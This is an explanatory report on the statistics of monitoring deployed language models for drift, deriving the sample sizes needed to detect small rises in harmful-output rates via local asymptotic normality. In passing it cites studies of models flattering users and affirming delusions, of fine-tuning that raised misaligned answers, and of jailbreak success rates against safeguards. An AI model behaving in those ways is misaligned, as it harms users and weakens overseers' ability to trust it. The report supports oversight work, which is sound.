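# How many samples it takes to detect a small rise in a deployed model's harmful-output rate

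## The monitoring problem and the statistics it needs

Drift monitoring means checking whether a deployed language model has begun to produce harmful outputs more often than before. Harmful outputs include instructions for a weapon, harassment, and replies that feed a user's delusions. Labelling every output carefully would cost too much, so the people responsible label each output in a sample as harmful or not and compare the harmful share with an earlier figure. A small sample is enough to reveal a large jump, but a small rise can go unnoticed in thousands of outputs because the harmful share varies between samples even when the model has not changed. A result from theoretical statistics called local asymptotic normality limits how small a rise any test can detect with a given number of independent samples.

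The rest of this report uses the example of an assistant with a harmful-output rate, p, of 1%. This means that one in a hundred of its outputs to a stated population of prompts counts as harmful under a stated rule. This rate is the baseline, p0. Someone suspects that the rate has risen to 1.2%. The drift, δ, would then be 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, and the relative drift, r, would be 0.002/0.01 = 0.2, or one fifth. No single user would notice this rise, but if the assistant gives a million outputs a day to these prompts, the number of harmful ones would rise from 10,000 to 12,000 a day.

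### A rate needs a population

A model's harmful-output rate depends on the prompts it receives. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced harassing content for 21.0% of a set of prompts that the company chose because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the same model did so in about 63 of every 100,000 turns of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of more than 300.

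*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fully stated population. Its 542 biology prompts, handwritten by fifteen specialists, consist of 398 that a model should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. An overall answer rate would not be a useful measure because it would count failures on the first group together with correct behaviour on the second, so the prompts have to come with a rule for what counts as harmful.

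Harmful-output rates in adversarial test suites, where people or programs try to make the model misbehave, are often a few percent or more. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt to extract help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For chemical weapons the figures are 1.4% and 5.7%. In the same month Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages meant to break the safeguards of various models. About 2.8% of the messages worked, with success rates ranging from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the weakest.

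OpenAI reports that many categories of harm appear only a few to a few dozen times per 100,000 turns in production traffic. The running example's rate of 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000, is therefore near the low end of the adversarial figures and far above the rate for most single categories in everyday use. An operator might see a 1% rate in conversations preselected for sensitive subjects, and the round number also keeps the arithmetic easy.

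### Why a deployed model changes under the same name

Drift is a concern because a provider can change most parts of a deployed system without changing the model name that users and programs call. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by where they happen. The provider may retrain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or store them at lower precision to save computing power. It may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), adjust the classifiers that screen messages, or route some requests to a different model. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the model currently in use is the one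 in its published safety evaluation.

Such changes happen often enough to be caught from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that repeatedly requests a single word-piece from a model and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a model, found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them in a little over four months. All but three of the changes involved models with public weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. The method is good at detecting that something changed, but it cannot show whether the harmful-output rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

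Some changes to a deployed model are accidental. From early August to early September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The company serves Claude on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), so a single model name covers several installations that can fail separately.

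In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to a system prompt to make its coding assistant less wordy. It removed the line four days later after finding that, combined with other prompt changes, it hurt code quality. Other product changes had already degraded the assistant that spring. Users complained, but the company at first found the complaints "challenging to distinguish from normal variation", and its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem. These changes reduced quality rather than increasing harm, but the same difficulty arises when monitoring for harmful outputs.

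Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment on nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0.07% to 0.68%. Changes can also go in different directions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology prompts rose by almost 30% during the three months in which the group finished its tests, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. Researchers have known about the problem since the early commercial services. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found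 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case that involves harm. It examines how ChatGPT responds to users who slide into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. An open model, Kimi K2, played the user and opened with one of fourteen prompts, such as one in which the speaker is sure that the building's elevators obey their thoughts. Each conversation ran for twenty turns. Graders then marked every reply for four positive behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

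They ran ChatGPT-5 through the gpt-5-chat-latest endpoint in early October 2025. An earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, had used the same endpoint and the same fourteen prompts in mid-August. Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones roughly tenfold in August, but by October positive behaviours were ahead by a margin of the same order. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations by hand and found a smaller difference in the same direction, with an average intensity of 5.05 for positive behaviours and 1.95 for negative ones.

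The two sets of tests also covered GPT-4o, whose scores stayed roughly level, so a difference between the testing set-ups is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's documentation describes the ChatGPT-5 endpoint as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind that name can be expected to change. One possible cause is an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model, which was meant to improve responses to people in distress and cut undesired responses by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Kirgis and colleagues do not name this update as the cause, and they ran their tests so close to that date that it is unclear whether the update was in place.

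Fourteen conversations are enough to detect a reversal on that scale. The change in the running example is much harder to detect. Kaplan similarly asks whether a rise in a misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9% is real, given that two runs of an unchanged model may also produce different rates. To answer that, one has to know how much two such runs usually differ.

### The noise in a yes-or-no outcome

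Give each sampled output the value 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The average of these values is the harmful share of the sample. Over the whole population the average is p, and a single value misses p by 1−p when the output is harmful and by p when it is harmless. The variance is the average of the squared misses:

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

At p = 1% the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at p = 50%, which is about twenty-five times as much. The low variance of a rare outcome makes a given absolute change easier to detect, but a fixed relative drift is also a smaller absolute change when the rate is low.

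For independent outputs the variances add up. The number of harmful outputs among n samples has variance np(1−p), and the harmful share has a typical error, called the standard error, of

√(p(1−p)/n)

With 1,000 samples and a rate of 1%, the standard error is √(0.0099/1000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points. This is about 1.6 times the drift in the example, which is 0.2 points.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that whether one output is harmful doesn't affect the chance that the next one is. Identically distributed means that all outputs come from the same population with the same rate. Twenty replies from one conversation are not independent, because a chatbot that has accepted a delusion on turn five will probably still accept it on turn six. Kirgis and colleagues accounted for this by averaging each conversation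 and calculating their error bars from the spread among the fourteen averages, although they had 280 graded replies for each version of the chatbot.

A related condition is stationarity, which means that the process producing the samples does not change over time, apart from the drift being tested. In Anthropic's case of April 2026, each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Timing alone can hide part of the drift. If the assistant's rate jumps from 1% to 1.2% halfway through the week of sampling, the expected harmful share for the week is 1.1%, which reflects only half of the increase.

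### Why 12 in 1,000 settles nothing

A statistical test compares two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that p is still 1%, and the alternative is that it has risen, in the example to 1.2%. The operator sets a threshold in advance and raises an alarm if the count of harmful outputs reaches it.

Such a rule can raise a false alarm or miss real drift. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that a single test reports drift when there is none. Power is the probability that the test reports drift of a stated size when it is present. Raising the threshold lowers both. For a given test, the usual way to reduce false alarms and increase power at the same time is to collect more samples.

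Suppose the operator labels 1,000 outputs and finds 12 harmful ones, a share of 1.2%, which matches the suspected new rate. An unchanged assistant would produce 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √9.9, or about 3.1, so 12 is only 0.64 standard deviations above the expected count. About 30% of samples from the unchanged assistant would contain 12 or more. If the rate had risen to 1.2%, the sample would still contain 10 or fewer about 35% of the time. A count of exactly 12 has a probability of 9.5% under the old rate and 11.5% under the new one, a ratio of 1.2, so it is very weak evidence of a rise.

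To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the operator must set the alarm threshold at 16 harmful outputs, since an unchanged assistant reaches 16 in just under 5% of samples and 15 in about 8%. An assistant whose harmful-output rate is 1.2% reaches 16 in only about 15% of samples. This percentage is the test's power, and it means the operator will miss the drift roughly six times out of seven.

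That test is one-sided, meaning it raises an alarm only when the count is high. A two-sided test also raises one when the count is unusually low, so it has to split its allowed false-alarm rate between the two ends. With 1,000 samples and a false-alarm rate of at most 2.5% at each end, it reports a change at 18 or more harmful outputs or at 3 or fewer, and its chance of detecting the rise to 1.2% drops to about 6%. A one-sided test suits an operator who cares only about a rise in harm, while a two-sided test suits one who wants to detect any change. The shift that Kirgis and colleagues found, for example, was an improvement, which a one-sided test for worsening would have missed.

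More samples help, but slowly. The following figures assume that the baseline of 1% is known exactly.

| Samples | Expected harmful outputs at 1% | Expected at 1.2% | Standard deviation at 1% | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 3.1 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 120 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 31 | 6.4 |

Taking ten times as many samples raises the ratio of extra harmful outputs to noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, because the extra outputs grow in proportion to n while the noise grows with its square root. Halving the standard error takes four times the labelling. If the baseline comes from an earlier sample of 1,000, it adds its own noise, and the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about 0.47 percentage points instead of 0.31. Published tests are far from being able to detect a drift as small as the one in the example.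 Kaplan's behavioural test, which uses 30 questions in six wordings each for the traits it was built to measure, can detect a drift of roughly 3 percentage points if nearly all the model's answers were aligned to begin with. For models whose answers vary more, the drift has to reach 6 to 11 points. The example's drift is a fifteenth of the 3-point figure.

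## How local asymptotic normality limits what any test can detect

If the labels are independent, the number of harmful outputs in a sample, such as 12 in 1,000, holds all the information in the labels about the harmful-output rate. Comparing this count with a threshold is the best possible test for a rise. Local asymptotic normality (LAN) gives a short formula for the power of that test, and therefore for the number of samples it needs.

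Lucien Le Cam introduced LAN in 1960 in "Locally asymptotically normal families of distributions". Yang's *Lucien Le Cam 1924–2000* (2002) traces the related idea of contiguity, explained below, to the same paper. Le Cam's abstract style delayed the work's impact. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *Lucien Le Cam*, other statisticians saw its potential after Jaroslav Hájek used it around 1970 to prove general theorems about the best possible estimates. A. W. van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998) is a standard modern treatment.

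### The likelihood ratio of a count

Suppose that K of n independent outputs are harmful. If the rate is p, the probability of that particular sequence of labels is p^K × (1−p)^(n−K), whatever order the harmful outputs came in. The likelihood ratio, Λ, is this probability under the new rate p0 + δ divided by the same probability under the old rate p0. Its logarithm is

log Λ = K log(1 + δ/p0) + (n − K) log(1 − δ/(1−p0))

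A positive log-likelihood ratio favours the new rate, and a negative one favours the old rate. For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, each harmful output adds log 1.2, or 0.182, and each harmless output subtracts 0.00202. Twelve harmful and 988 harmless outputs give a total of 0.19, which corresponds to the likelihood ratio of 1.2 found earlier.

LAN describes how this sum behaves when the sample is large and the drift is small. We write the drift as δ = h/√n, where h is a fixed number called the local parameter. A drift of 0.002 with 1,000 samples corresponds to h = 0.002 × √1000 ≈ 0.063. For small x, log(1+x) is close to x − x²/2, and applying this approximation to both logarithms gives terms in h and h².

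The terms in h add up to hΔn, where

Δn = (K − np0) / (√n × p0(1−p0))

Apart from the scaling, Δn is the number of harmful outputs above or below what the old rate would lead one to expect.

The terms in h² add up to −(h²/2n) × [K/p0² + (n−K)/(1−p0)²]. In a large sample K/n is close to p0, so the bracket is close to n/p0 + n/(1−p0), which equals n/(p0(1−p0)). The h² terms therefore approach −h²I/2, where I = 1/(p0(1−p0)) is the Fisher information of a single label. The remaining terms are of order h³/√n and vanish as n grows. The result is the LAN expansion:

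log Λ = hΔn − h²I/2 + a remainder that goes to zero

For 12 harmful outputs in 1,000, hΔn is 0.404 and h²I/2 is 0.202, so the expansion gives a log-likelihood ratio of 0.404 − 0.202 = 0.202. The exact value is 0.190.

The Fisher information I is the variance of a label's score, which is the slope of its log-probability as the rate changes. At a rate of p0 = 1%, the score is 1/p0 = 100 for a harmful output and −1/(1−p0) = −1.01 for a harmless one. The average score is zero, so I = 0.01 × 100² + 0.99 × 1.01² = 101. Harmful outputs contribute 100 of those 101 units, although they make up only one label in a hundred.

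K is a sum of n independent labels, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal curve. Under the old rate, Δn has mean 0 and variance I, so log Λ is approximately normal with mean −h²I/2 and variance h²I. Under the new rate, the expected count is higher by h√n. This raises the mean of Δn by hI and the mean of log Λ to +h²I/2, while the variance stays the same in the limit. Any test has to distinguish these two normal curves, whose centres are h√I standard deviations apart. For the example with 1,000 samples, that is 0.64, the same gap as in the earlier comparison of expected counts.

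The same expansion holds for many outcomes besides yes-or-no labels. Duchi (2021), in *A few notes on contiguity, asymptotics, and local asymptotic normality*, proves it for independent samples from any family of distributions that meets a smoothness condition: the square roots of the probabilities must have a derivative with respect to the parameter, on average over the outcomes. A yes-or-no label meets this condition at every rate strictly between 0 and 1.

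### From n labels to one normal observation

Dividing Δn by I gives Z = √n × (K/n − p0), the observed share minus the baseline, multiplied by √n. In large samples, Z behaves like a single draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean h and known variance 1/I = p0(1−p0). For such a draw, the log-likelihood ratio of mean h against mean 0 is hIZ − h²I/2, which is the LAN expansion without the remainder.

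This one-draw problem is the Gaussian limit experiment. At a baseline of 1%, the draw has a standard deviation of √0.0099, or 0.0995. With 1,000 samples and a drift of 0.002, the operator has to decide from that one draw whether its mean is 0 or 0.063. *Local Asymptotic Normality* (van der Vaart, 2012), a chapter of the 1998 textbook that went online in 2012, explains that this reduction is useful because the normal problem is easy to analyse and the answers carry over to the original one.

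The reduction has to cover every test on the original labels, including randomised ones. The lecture note *Asymptotically Normal Experiments* gives a short proof. For any sequence of tests, one for each sample size, the joint distribution of the test's decision and Δn converges along some subsequence of sample sizes. In the limit, the likelihood ratio depends on the data only through Δn, so reweighting the joint distribution by this ratio gives the limiting probability of an alarm at any h. Averaging the decision over everything except Δn then gives a rule that uses only the normal observation and matches the original tests' limiting alarm probability at each h.

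For any test on the labels, some test on the single normal draw therefore has the same limiting power. Van der Vaart (2012) concludes in *Efficiency of Tests*, another chapter of the textbook, that the best tests in the limit experiment give "absolute upper bounds for the power" of tests in the original problem.

The proof depends on contiguity. One sequence of distributions is contiguous to another if an event's probability goes to zero under the first whenever it goes to zero under the second. When the drift is h/√n, the distributions under the old and new rates are contiguous in both directions, so no event can become nearly impossible under one rate while remaining reasonably likely under the other.

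A drift of fixed size violates this condition. Suppose a test raises an alarm when more than 1.1% of the sampled outputs are harmful. With 100,000 samples, the probability of an alarm is below 0.1% if the true rate is 1% and above 99% if it is 1.2%. As the sample grows further, these probabilities approach 0 and 1.

The remainder in the LAN expansion vanishes under the old rate, and contiguity guarantees that it also vanishes under the new one. Contiguity also lets us apply Le Cam's third lemma, which gives the distribution of Δn under the new rate from its behaviour under the old rate alone.

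The normal limit implies contiguity. Under the old rate, the likelihood ratio Λ averages 1, because weighting the old probabilities by Λ gives the new probabilities, which add up to 1. If log Λ is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then Λ averages e^(μ + σ²/2), which equals 1 only when μ = −σ²/2. The LAN limit has this form, with mean −h²I/2 and variance h²I. Duchi shows that a limit of this form makes the two sequences of distributions contiguous in both directions.

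### Why the drift shrinks as 1/√n

The analysis lets the drift shrink as the sample size n grows because this gives a useful approximation, not because real drift depends on the sample size. If the drift stayed fixed, the power of any sensible test would approach 100% as n went to infinity, and so would the power of a test that ignored every second label. We therefore couldn't use the limit to compare how many samples the tests need. Van der Vaart (2012), in *Relative Efficiency of Tests*, instead judges tests by their power at alternatives that approach the null hypothesis, and compares two tests by the ratio of the sample sizes they need for the same performance. By this measure, the test that ignores every second label needs twice as many samples.

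Only one rate of shrinking keeps the problem at a constant difficulty. Start with 1,000 samples and a drift of 0.002, which produces 2 extra harmful outputs on average against a standard deviation of 3.1, and then increase the sample to 100,000:

- If the drift stays at 0.002, there are 200 extra harmful outputs against a standard deviation of 31, and detection is almost certain.
- If the drift shrinks in proportion to 1/n, to 0.00002, there are still only 2 extra harmful outputs against a standard deviation of 31. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then has a power of less than 6%, so it is hardly better than raising alarms at random.
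- If the drift shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to 0.0002, there are 20 extra harmful outputs against a standard deviation of 31. The gap is 0.64 standard deviations, as it was with 1,000 samples.

To apply the theory, the operator calculates h = δ√n from the actual drift δ and sample size n, then uses the normal limit to find the power.

Duchi also derives the 1/√n scale from the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two yes-or-no outcomes with rates p and q, the squared distance is 1 − √(pq) − √((1−p)(1−q)). If the squared distance for one sample is d², then for n independent samples it is 1 − (1−d²)^n. For a drift of h/√n, this approaches 1 − exp(−h²I/8) as n grows, where I is the Fisher information in one sample. This limit is strictly between 0 and 1, so the two rates remain only partly distinguishable however large n becomes.

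The distance also gives a lower bound on the errors of any test, at every sample size and without a normal approximation. The false-alarm probability plus the probability of missing the drift is at least 1 − √(1 − (1−d²)^(2n)). For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, this bound is 0.70 with 1,000 samples, 0.22 with 10,000, and less than 0.0001 with 100,000. For the earlier test with a threshold of 16 harmful outputs, the two probabilities add up to about 0.90. An operator could reduce that total by accepting more false alarms, but no test of those 1,000 labels could bring it below 0.70.

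### The best possible power and the sample size

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) gives the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, with a random choice at the threshold if needed to make the false-alarm rate exactly α. In harm monitoring, log Λ increases with K, the number of harmful outputs, so a threshold on the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a threshold on K. That threshold depends on α and p0 but not on the new rate, so the same test is best against a rise to 1.1%, 1.2% or 2%. The operator can therefore use it without guessing how large the drift will be.

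The normal limit gives the power of this test. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and let z(q) be the value below which it falls with probability q, so that z(0.95) = 1.645. Under the old rate log Λ has mean −h²I/2 and standard deviation h√I, so a false-alarm rate of α requires the threshold

−h²I/2 + z(1−α) × h√I

Under the new rate the mean is +h²I/2. The threshold then lies z(1−α) − h√I standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is

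power = Φ(h√I − z(1−α))

This formula is an upper bound on the limiting power of every sequence of tests with the required false-alarm rate. Karmakar, Lahiry and Yamagata (2026) restate this classical result in an appendix to *Asymptotic efficiency of tests for quantum statistical models*, which extends the theory to measurements on quantum systems. For harm labels, a simple test attains the bound by raising an alarm when (K − np0)/√(np0(1−p0)) exceeds z(1−α).

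To find the sample size for a required power, set h√I equal to z(1−α) + z(power), substitute δ√n for h, and solve for n:

n = (z(1−α) + z(power))² × p0(1−p0) / δ²

A false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% are common choices. For these, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% then takes 6.18 × 0.0099 / 0.002², or about 15,300 labelled outputs. The following figures use the same rise and false-alarm rate.

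| Samples | h | h√I | Best possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 15,300 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 6.4 | over 99.99% |

Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable drift:

δ = (z(1−α) + z(power)) × √(p0(1−p0)/n)

With 10,000 samples this is 0.25 percentage points.

### The conditions behind the formula

The Neyman–Pearson lemma holds exactly at every sample size, so counting harmful outputs is the best test even with 50 labels, but the formula for the test's power is an approximation. With 1,000 samples the formula gives a power of 16%, while the exact calculation gave about 15% for a threshold of 16 harmful outputs. Part of the difference arises because counts are whole numbers, so a threshold usually cannot produce a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Han (2021), in *Local Asymptotic Normality (LAN) and asymptotic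 theorems*, notes that classical results of this kind are restricted to large samples, models with a fixed number of parameters, and small neighbourhoods of one parameter value. The second restriction hardly matters for a yes-or-no label, which has a single parameter. Because of the third, the formula can be well off for a jump as large as 1% to 5%, although such a jump is easy to detect anyway.

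Independence matters more, although LAN does not require it. Yang notes that Le Cam's 1960 paper dropped the requirement that samples be independent and identically distributed, and the definition that Karmakar and colleagues use also covers dependent samples. But when samples are correlated, the information per sample is generally not 1/(p0(1−p0)), and an operator who uses that value in the formula anyway may get a sample size that is much too small.

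The formula also treats the baseline as known. Van der Vaart states this condition for LAN in general: the parameter value around which the expansion takes place "should be regarded as known". An operator who has only an earlier sample for comparison has two unknown rates and wants to know their difference. The power bound that Karmakar and colleagues give for such cases replaces h√I with the shift in the quantity of interest divided by that quantity's standard deviation in the limit experiment. If the two samples are equal in size, the variance of the difference is 2p0(1−p0), so the required n doubles from 15,300 to about 30,600 labels from each period, or 61,200 in total.

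The formula covers a single one-sided test with a sample size fixed in advance. For an operator who wants to detect both rises and falls, no single test is best, because a one-sided test always has more power in its own direction. Theorists therefore restrict the search to unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to raise an alarm when the rate has changed as when it has not. In the normal problem, the best unbiased test is the usual two-sided test with equal tails.

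The bound applies to tests that use only the harm labels. The full text of an output contains more information than its label, and a test that uses the text may detect a change in the model with fewer samples.

### The same limit for a model's weights

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) applies local asymptotic normality (LAN) directly to language models. It considers a user who cannot see the model's probabilities. The user sends the same prompt n times and records the first token (word-piece) of each reply to test whether the model has changed since an earlier date, even in ways unrelated to harm.

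A model gives each of the d tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, θ, which then change to θ + (s/√n)h. Here, unlike earlier, h is a unit vector in the space of all weights. It sets the direction of the change, and s sets the size. One direction might correspond to a little more fine-tuning on medical questions, and another to rounding every weight to lower precision.

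The Jacobian, J, is a table with a row for each token and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that token's probability changes as that weight increases. One token is omitted because the probabilities add up to 1, so the others determine its probability. Multiplying J by h gives the rates at which the token probabilities change when the weights move in direction h. If a change in weights leaves the first-token probabilities for this prompt unaltered, Jh is zero and the user cannot detect the change from those tokens.

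The third ingredient, F, is the covariance matrix of one sampled token and describes the noise. Its diagonal entries are the variances pⱼ(1−pⱼ), and its other entries are the covariances −pᵢpⱼ, which are negative because a reply that starts with one token cannot start with another. F is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, just as the variance p0(1−p0) is the inverse of I for a single yes-or-no label.

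The paper's Theorem 3.1 combines the three in a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR²(h) = hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. As n grows, the probability that the best test misses the change approaches Φ(z(1−α) − s × SNR(h)) for positive s. The limiting power is therefore Φ(s × SNR(h) − z(1−α)), which is the earlier power formula with s × SNR(h) in place of h√I. The difficulty of detecting a small change of a given kind depends only on SNR(h), even for a model with billions of weights and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

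The paper's proof gives a simpler equivalent of the matrix expression, which is the sum over all d tokens of the squared rate at which each token's probability moves, divided by that probability. Suppose that replies to some prompt begin with "Sure" half the time, "Here" 30% of the time and "I" 20% of the time, and that only the replies beginning with "I" are refusals. An update moves one percentage point from "Here" to "Sure". The sum is then 0.01²/0.5 + 0.01²/0.3 = 0.00053, so the best test needs 6.18/0.00053, or about 11,600 replies, for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. A user who recorded only whether each reply was a refusal could not detect the update with any number of replies, because the refusal rate would still be 20%.

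Replacing the token with a harm label leads back to the simple formula. There are now two outcomes, harmful with probability p0 and harmless with probability 1−p0. A drift of δ raises the first probability by δ and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum is

δ²/p0 + δ²/(1−p0) = δ²/(p0(1−p0))

Multiplying by n gives s² × SNR²(h) = nδ²/(p0(1−p0)), which is the square of h√I in the earlier notation. Here the matrix F reduces to the single number p0(1−p0), and the drift is δ = (s/√n)Jh. The operator does not need to know J or the direction of the weight change, because δ already includes their combined effect. The theorem concerns repeated answers to one prompt, but the calculation for harm labels also works if each sample uses a new prompt drawn at random from the stated population, because each label is then an independent yes-or-no outcome with rate p.

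The harm label has another advantage over the token. The theorem gives the power of a test designed to detect a change from one known set of token probabilities to another. A user who doesn't know how the probabilities will move can't design that test, and a test that covers many directions has less power in each. A harmful-output rate can only go up or down, so a test for a rise doesn't lose power by covering many directions. This fits van der Vaart's account of the limit problem, in which a single best test exists when the hypothesis restricts just one linear combination of the parameters.

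Chauvin and colleagues use three main assumptions in the proof, and they differ in how much they matter for harm monitoring. The first is that separate generations are independent, which matters as much for harm labels as for tokens. They assume this "for analytical tractability", and they consider only the first token because later tokens depend on earlier ones. The proof uses independence to write the likelihood as a product and again to show that the token frequencies become normal under the changed model. The usual central limit theorem does not apply directly at that second step, because the changed distribution is different for each n. Chauvin and colleagues calculate the limit from the characteristic function, a transform that completely determines a distribution, instead of using contiguity and Le Cam's third lemma as textbooks do.

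The second assumption is that the token probabilities are a differentiable function of the weights, so that a small change in the weights produces a nearly proportional change in the probabilities. Harm monitoring doesn't need this assumption. The binomial derivation uses only the rates, whatever caused the drift, so it also covers a rewritten system prompt or a routing fault that doesn't change the weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention that Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. If a fault sent 16% of an assistant's requests to servers with a harmful-output rate of 2.25%, and the rest stayed at 1%, the overall rate would be 1.2%. The required sample size would be the same as for a retrained model with that rate, provided that the sampled requests were independent.

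The third assumption is that every outcome has a probability bounded away from zero. The proof divides the shift in each probability by the probability itself and drops the cubes of these ratios, which is accurate only when the ratios are small. A language model gives most tokens a tiny probability, so the normal approximation may need an enormous sample to be accurate for all of them. A harm label has two outcomes, but one of them is rare. At a 1% baseline, 15,300 samples contain about 153 harmful outputs, enough for a normal curve to describe the count well. At a baseline of one in 100,000, the same sample would contain 0.15 on average, too few for the normal approximation to work.

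## Working out the number of samples, including when harm is rare

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the normal approximation gives a sample size of n = 6.18 × p0(1−p0)/δ², where p0 is the baseline rate and δ is the rise to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes 6.18 × 0.09/0.01², or about 5,600 labelled outputs. If the baseline is 10 per 100,000, detecting the same 10% relative rise takes about 6.2 million.

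| Change in rate | Relative drift | Samples, known baseline | Samples in each of two groups, estimated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 10% | 5,600 | 11,100 |
| 10% to 12% | 20% | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 10% | 61,200 | 122,400 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 20% | 15,300 | 30,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 20% | 154,000 | 309,000 |
| 10 to 12 per 100,000 | 20% | 1.55 million | 3.1 million |
| 10 to 11 per 100,000 | 10% | 6.2 million | 12.4 million |

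These figures are slightly too low because the formula uses the variance at the old rate for both hypotheses. In the limit the two variances are equal, but in a finite sample the count varies more after a rise. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula that keeps the two variances apart. With p1 for the new rate, it is

n = (z(1−α)√(p0(1−p0)) + z(power)√(p1(1−p1)))² / δ²

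For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, this gives 16,300 samples instead of 15,300. NIST also describes a continuity correction, which adds 1/δ to the sample size to allow for counts being whole numbers. Here it adds 500, making 16,800. An exact calculation confirms that 15,300 is a little too few. With that many samples, an alarm at 174 or more harmful outputs has a false-alarm rate of 5.0% and a power of 77%, not 80%. For the relative drifts of 10% and 20% in the table, the simple formula gives sample sizes that are 5 to 10% too low. The gap grows quickly for larger drifts. In NIST's example, a factory wants 90% power to detect a rise in its defect rate from 10% to 20%. The simple formula gives 77 items, while NIST's gives 102, or 112 with the correction.

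### When the baseline is an estimate

The last column of the table applies when the baseline comes from an earlier sample of the same size as the new one, which doubles the number of labels needed from each period.

The two samples need not be equal. If the earlier one has m outputs and the new one has n, the variance of the difference is p0(1−p0) × (1/m + 1/n). Let N be the sample size for a known baseline, such as 15,300 for the running example. The requirement is then

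1/m + 1/n = 1/N

With a baseline sample of 100,000, the operator needs 18,100 new labels to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%. With a baseline sample of 15,300, no number of new labels is enough, because the sampling error in the baseline alone is already as large as the test can tolerate. For a single comparison, equal samples need the fewest labels in total. An operator who plans many comparisons against the same baseline is better off making the baseline sample several times larger than N, although any error in it will shift every comparison in the same direction.

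Williams and colleagues found harassing content in 56.0 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns under GPT-5.2 and 63.4 under GPT-5.4, a relative rise of 13%. Detecting a rise of that size from a known baseline rate would take about 632,000 turns. They graded one reply in each of about 200,000 conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and 700,000 from the GPT-5.4 period. With only 200,000 baseline conversations, a test cannot reach 80% power to detect such a rise, however many GPT-5.4 conversations it includes.

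### What a fixed budget can detect

Often the operator can label only a fixed number of outputs, n, and wants to know how small a drift they can detect. At the same false-alarm rate and power, the minimum detectable drift is 2.49 × √(p0(1−p0)/n). The following figures are for 10,000 labelled outputs and a known baseline.

| Baseline | Expected harmful outputs | Minimum detectable drift | As a relative drift |
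|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.75 points | 7.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.25 points | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.079 points | 79% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.025 points | 249% |

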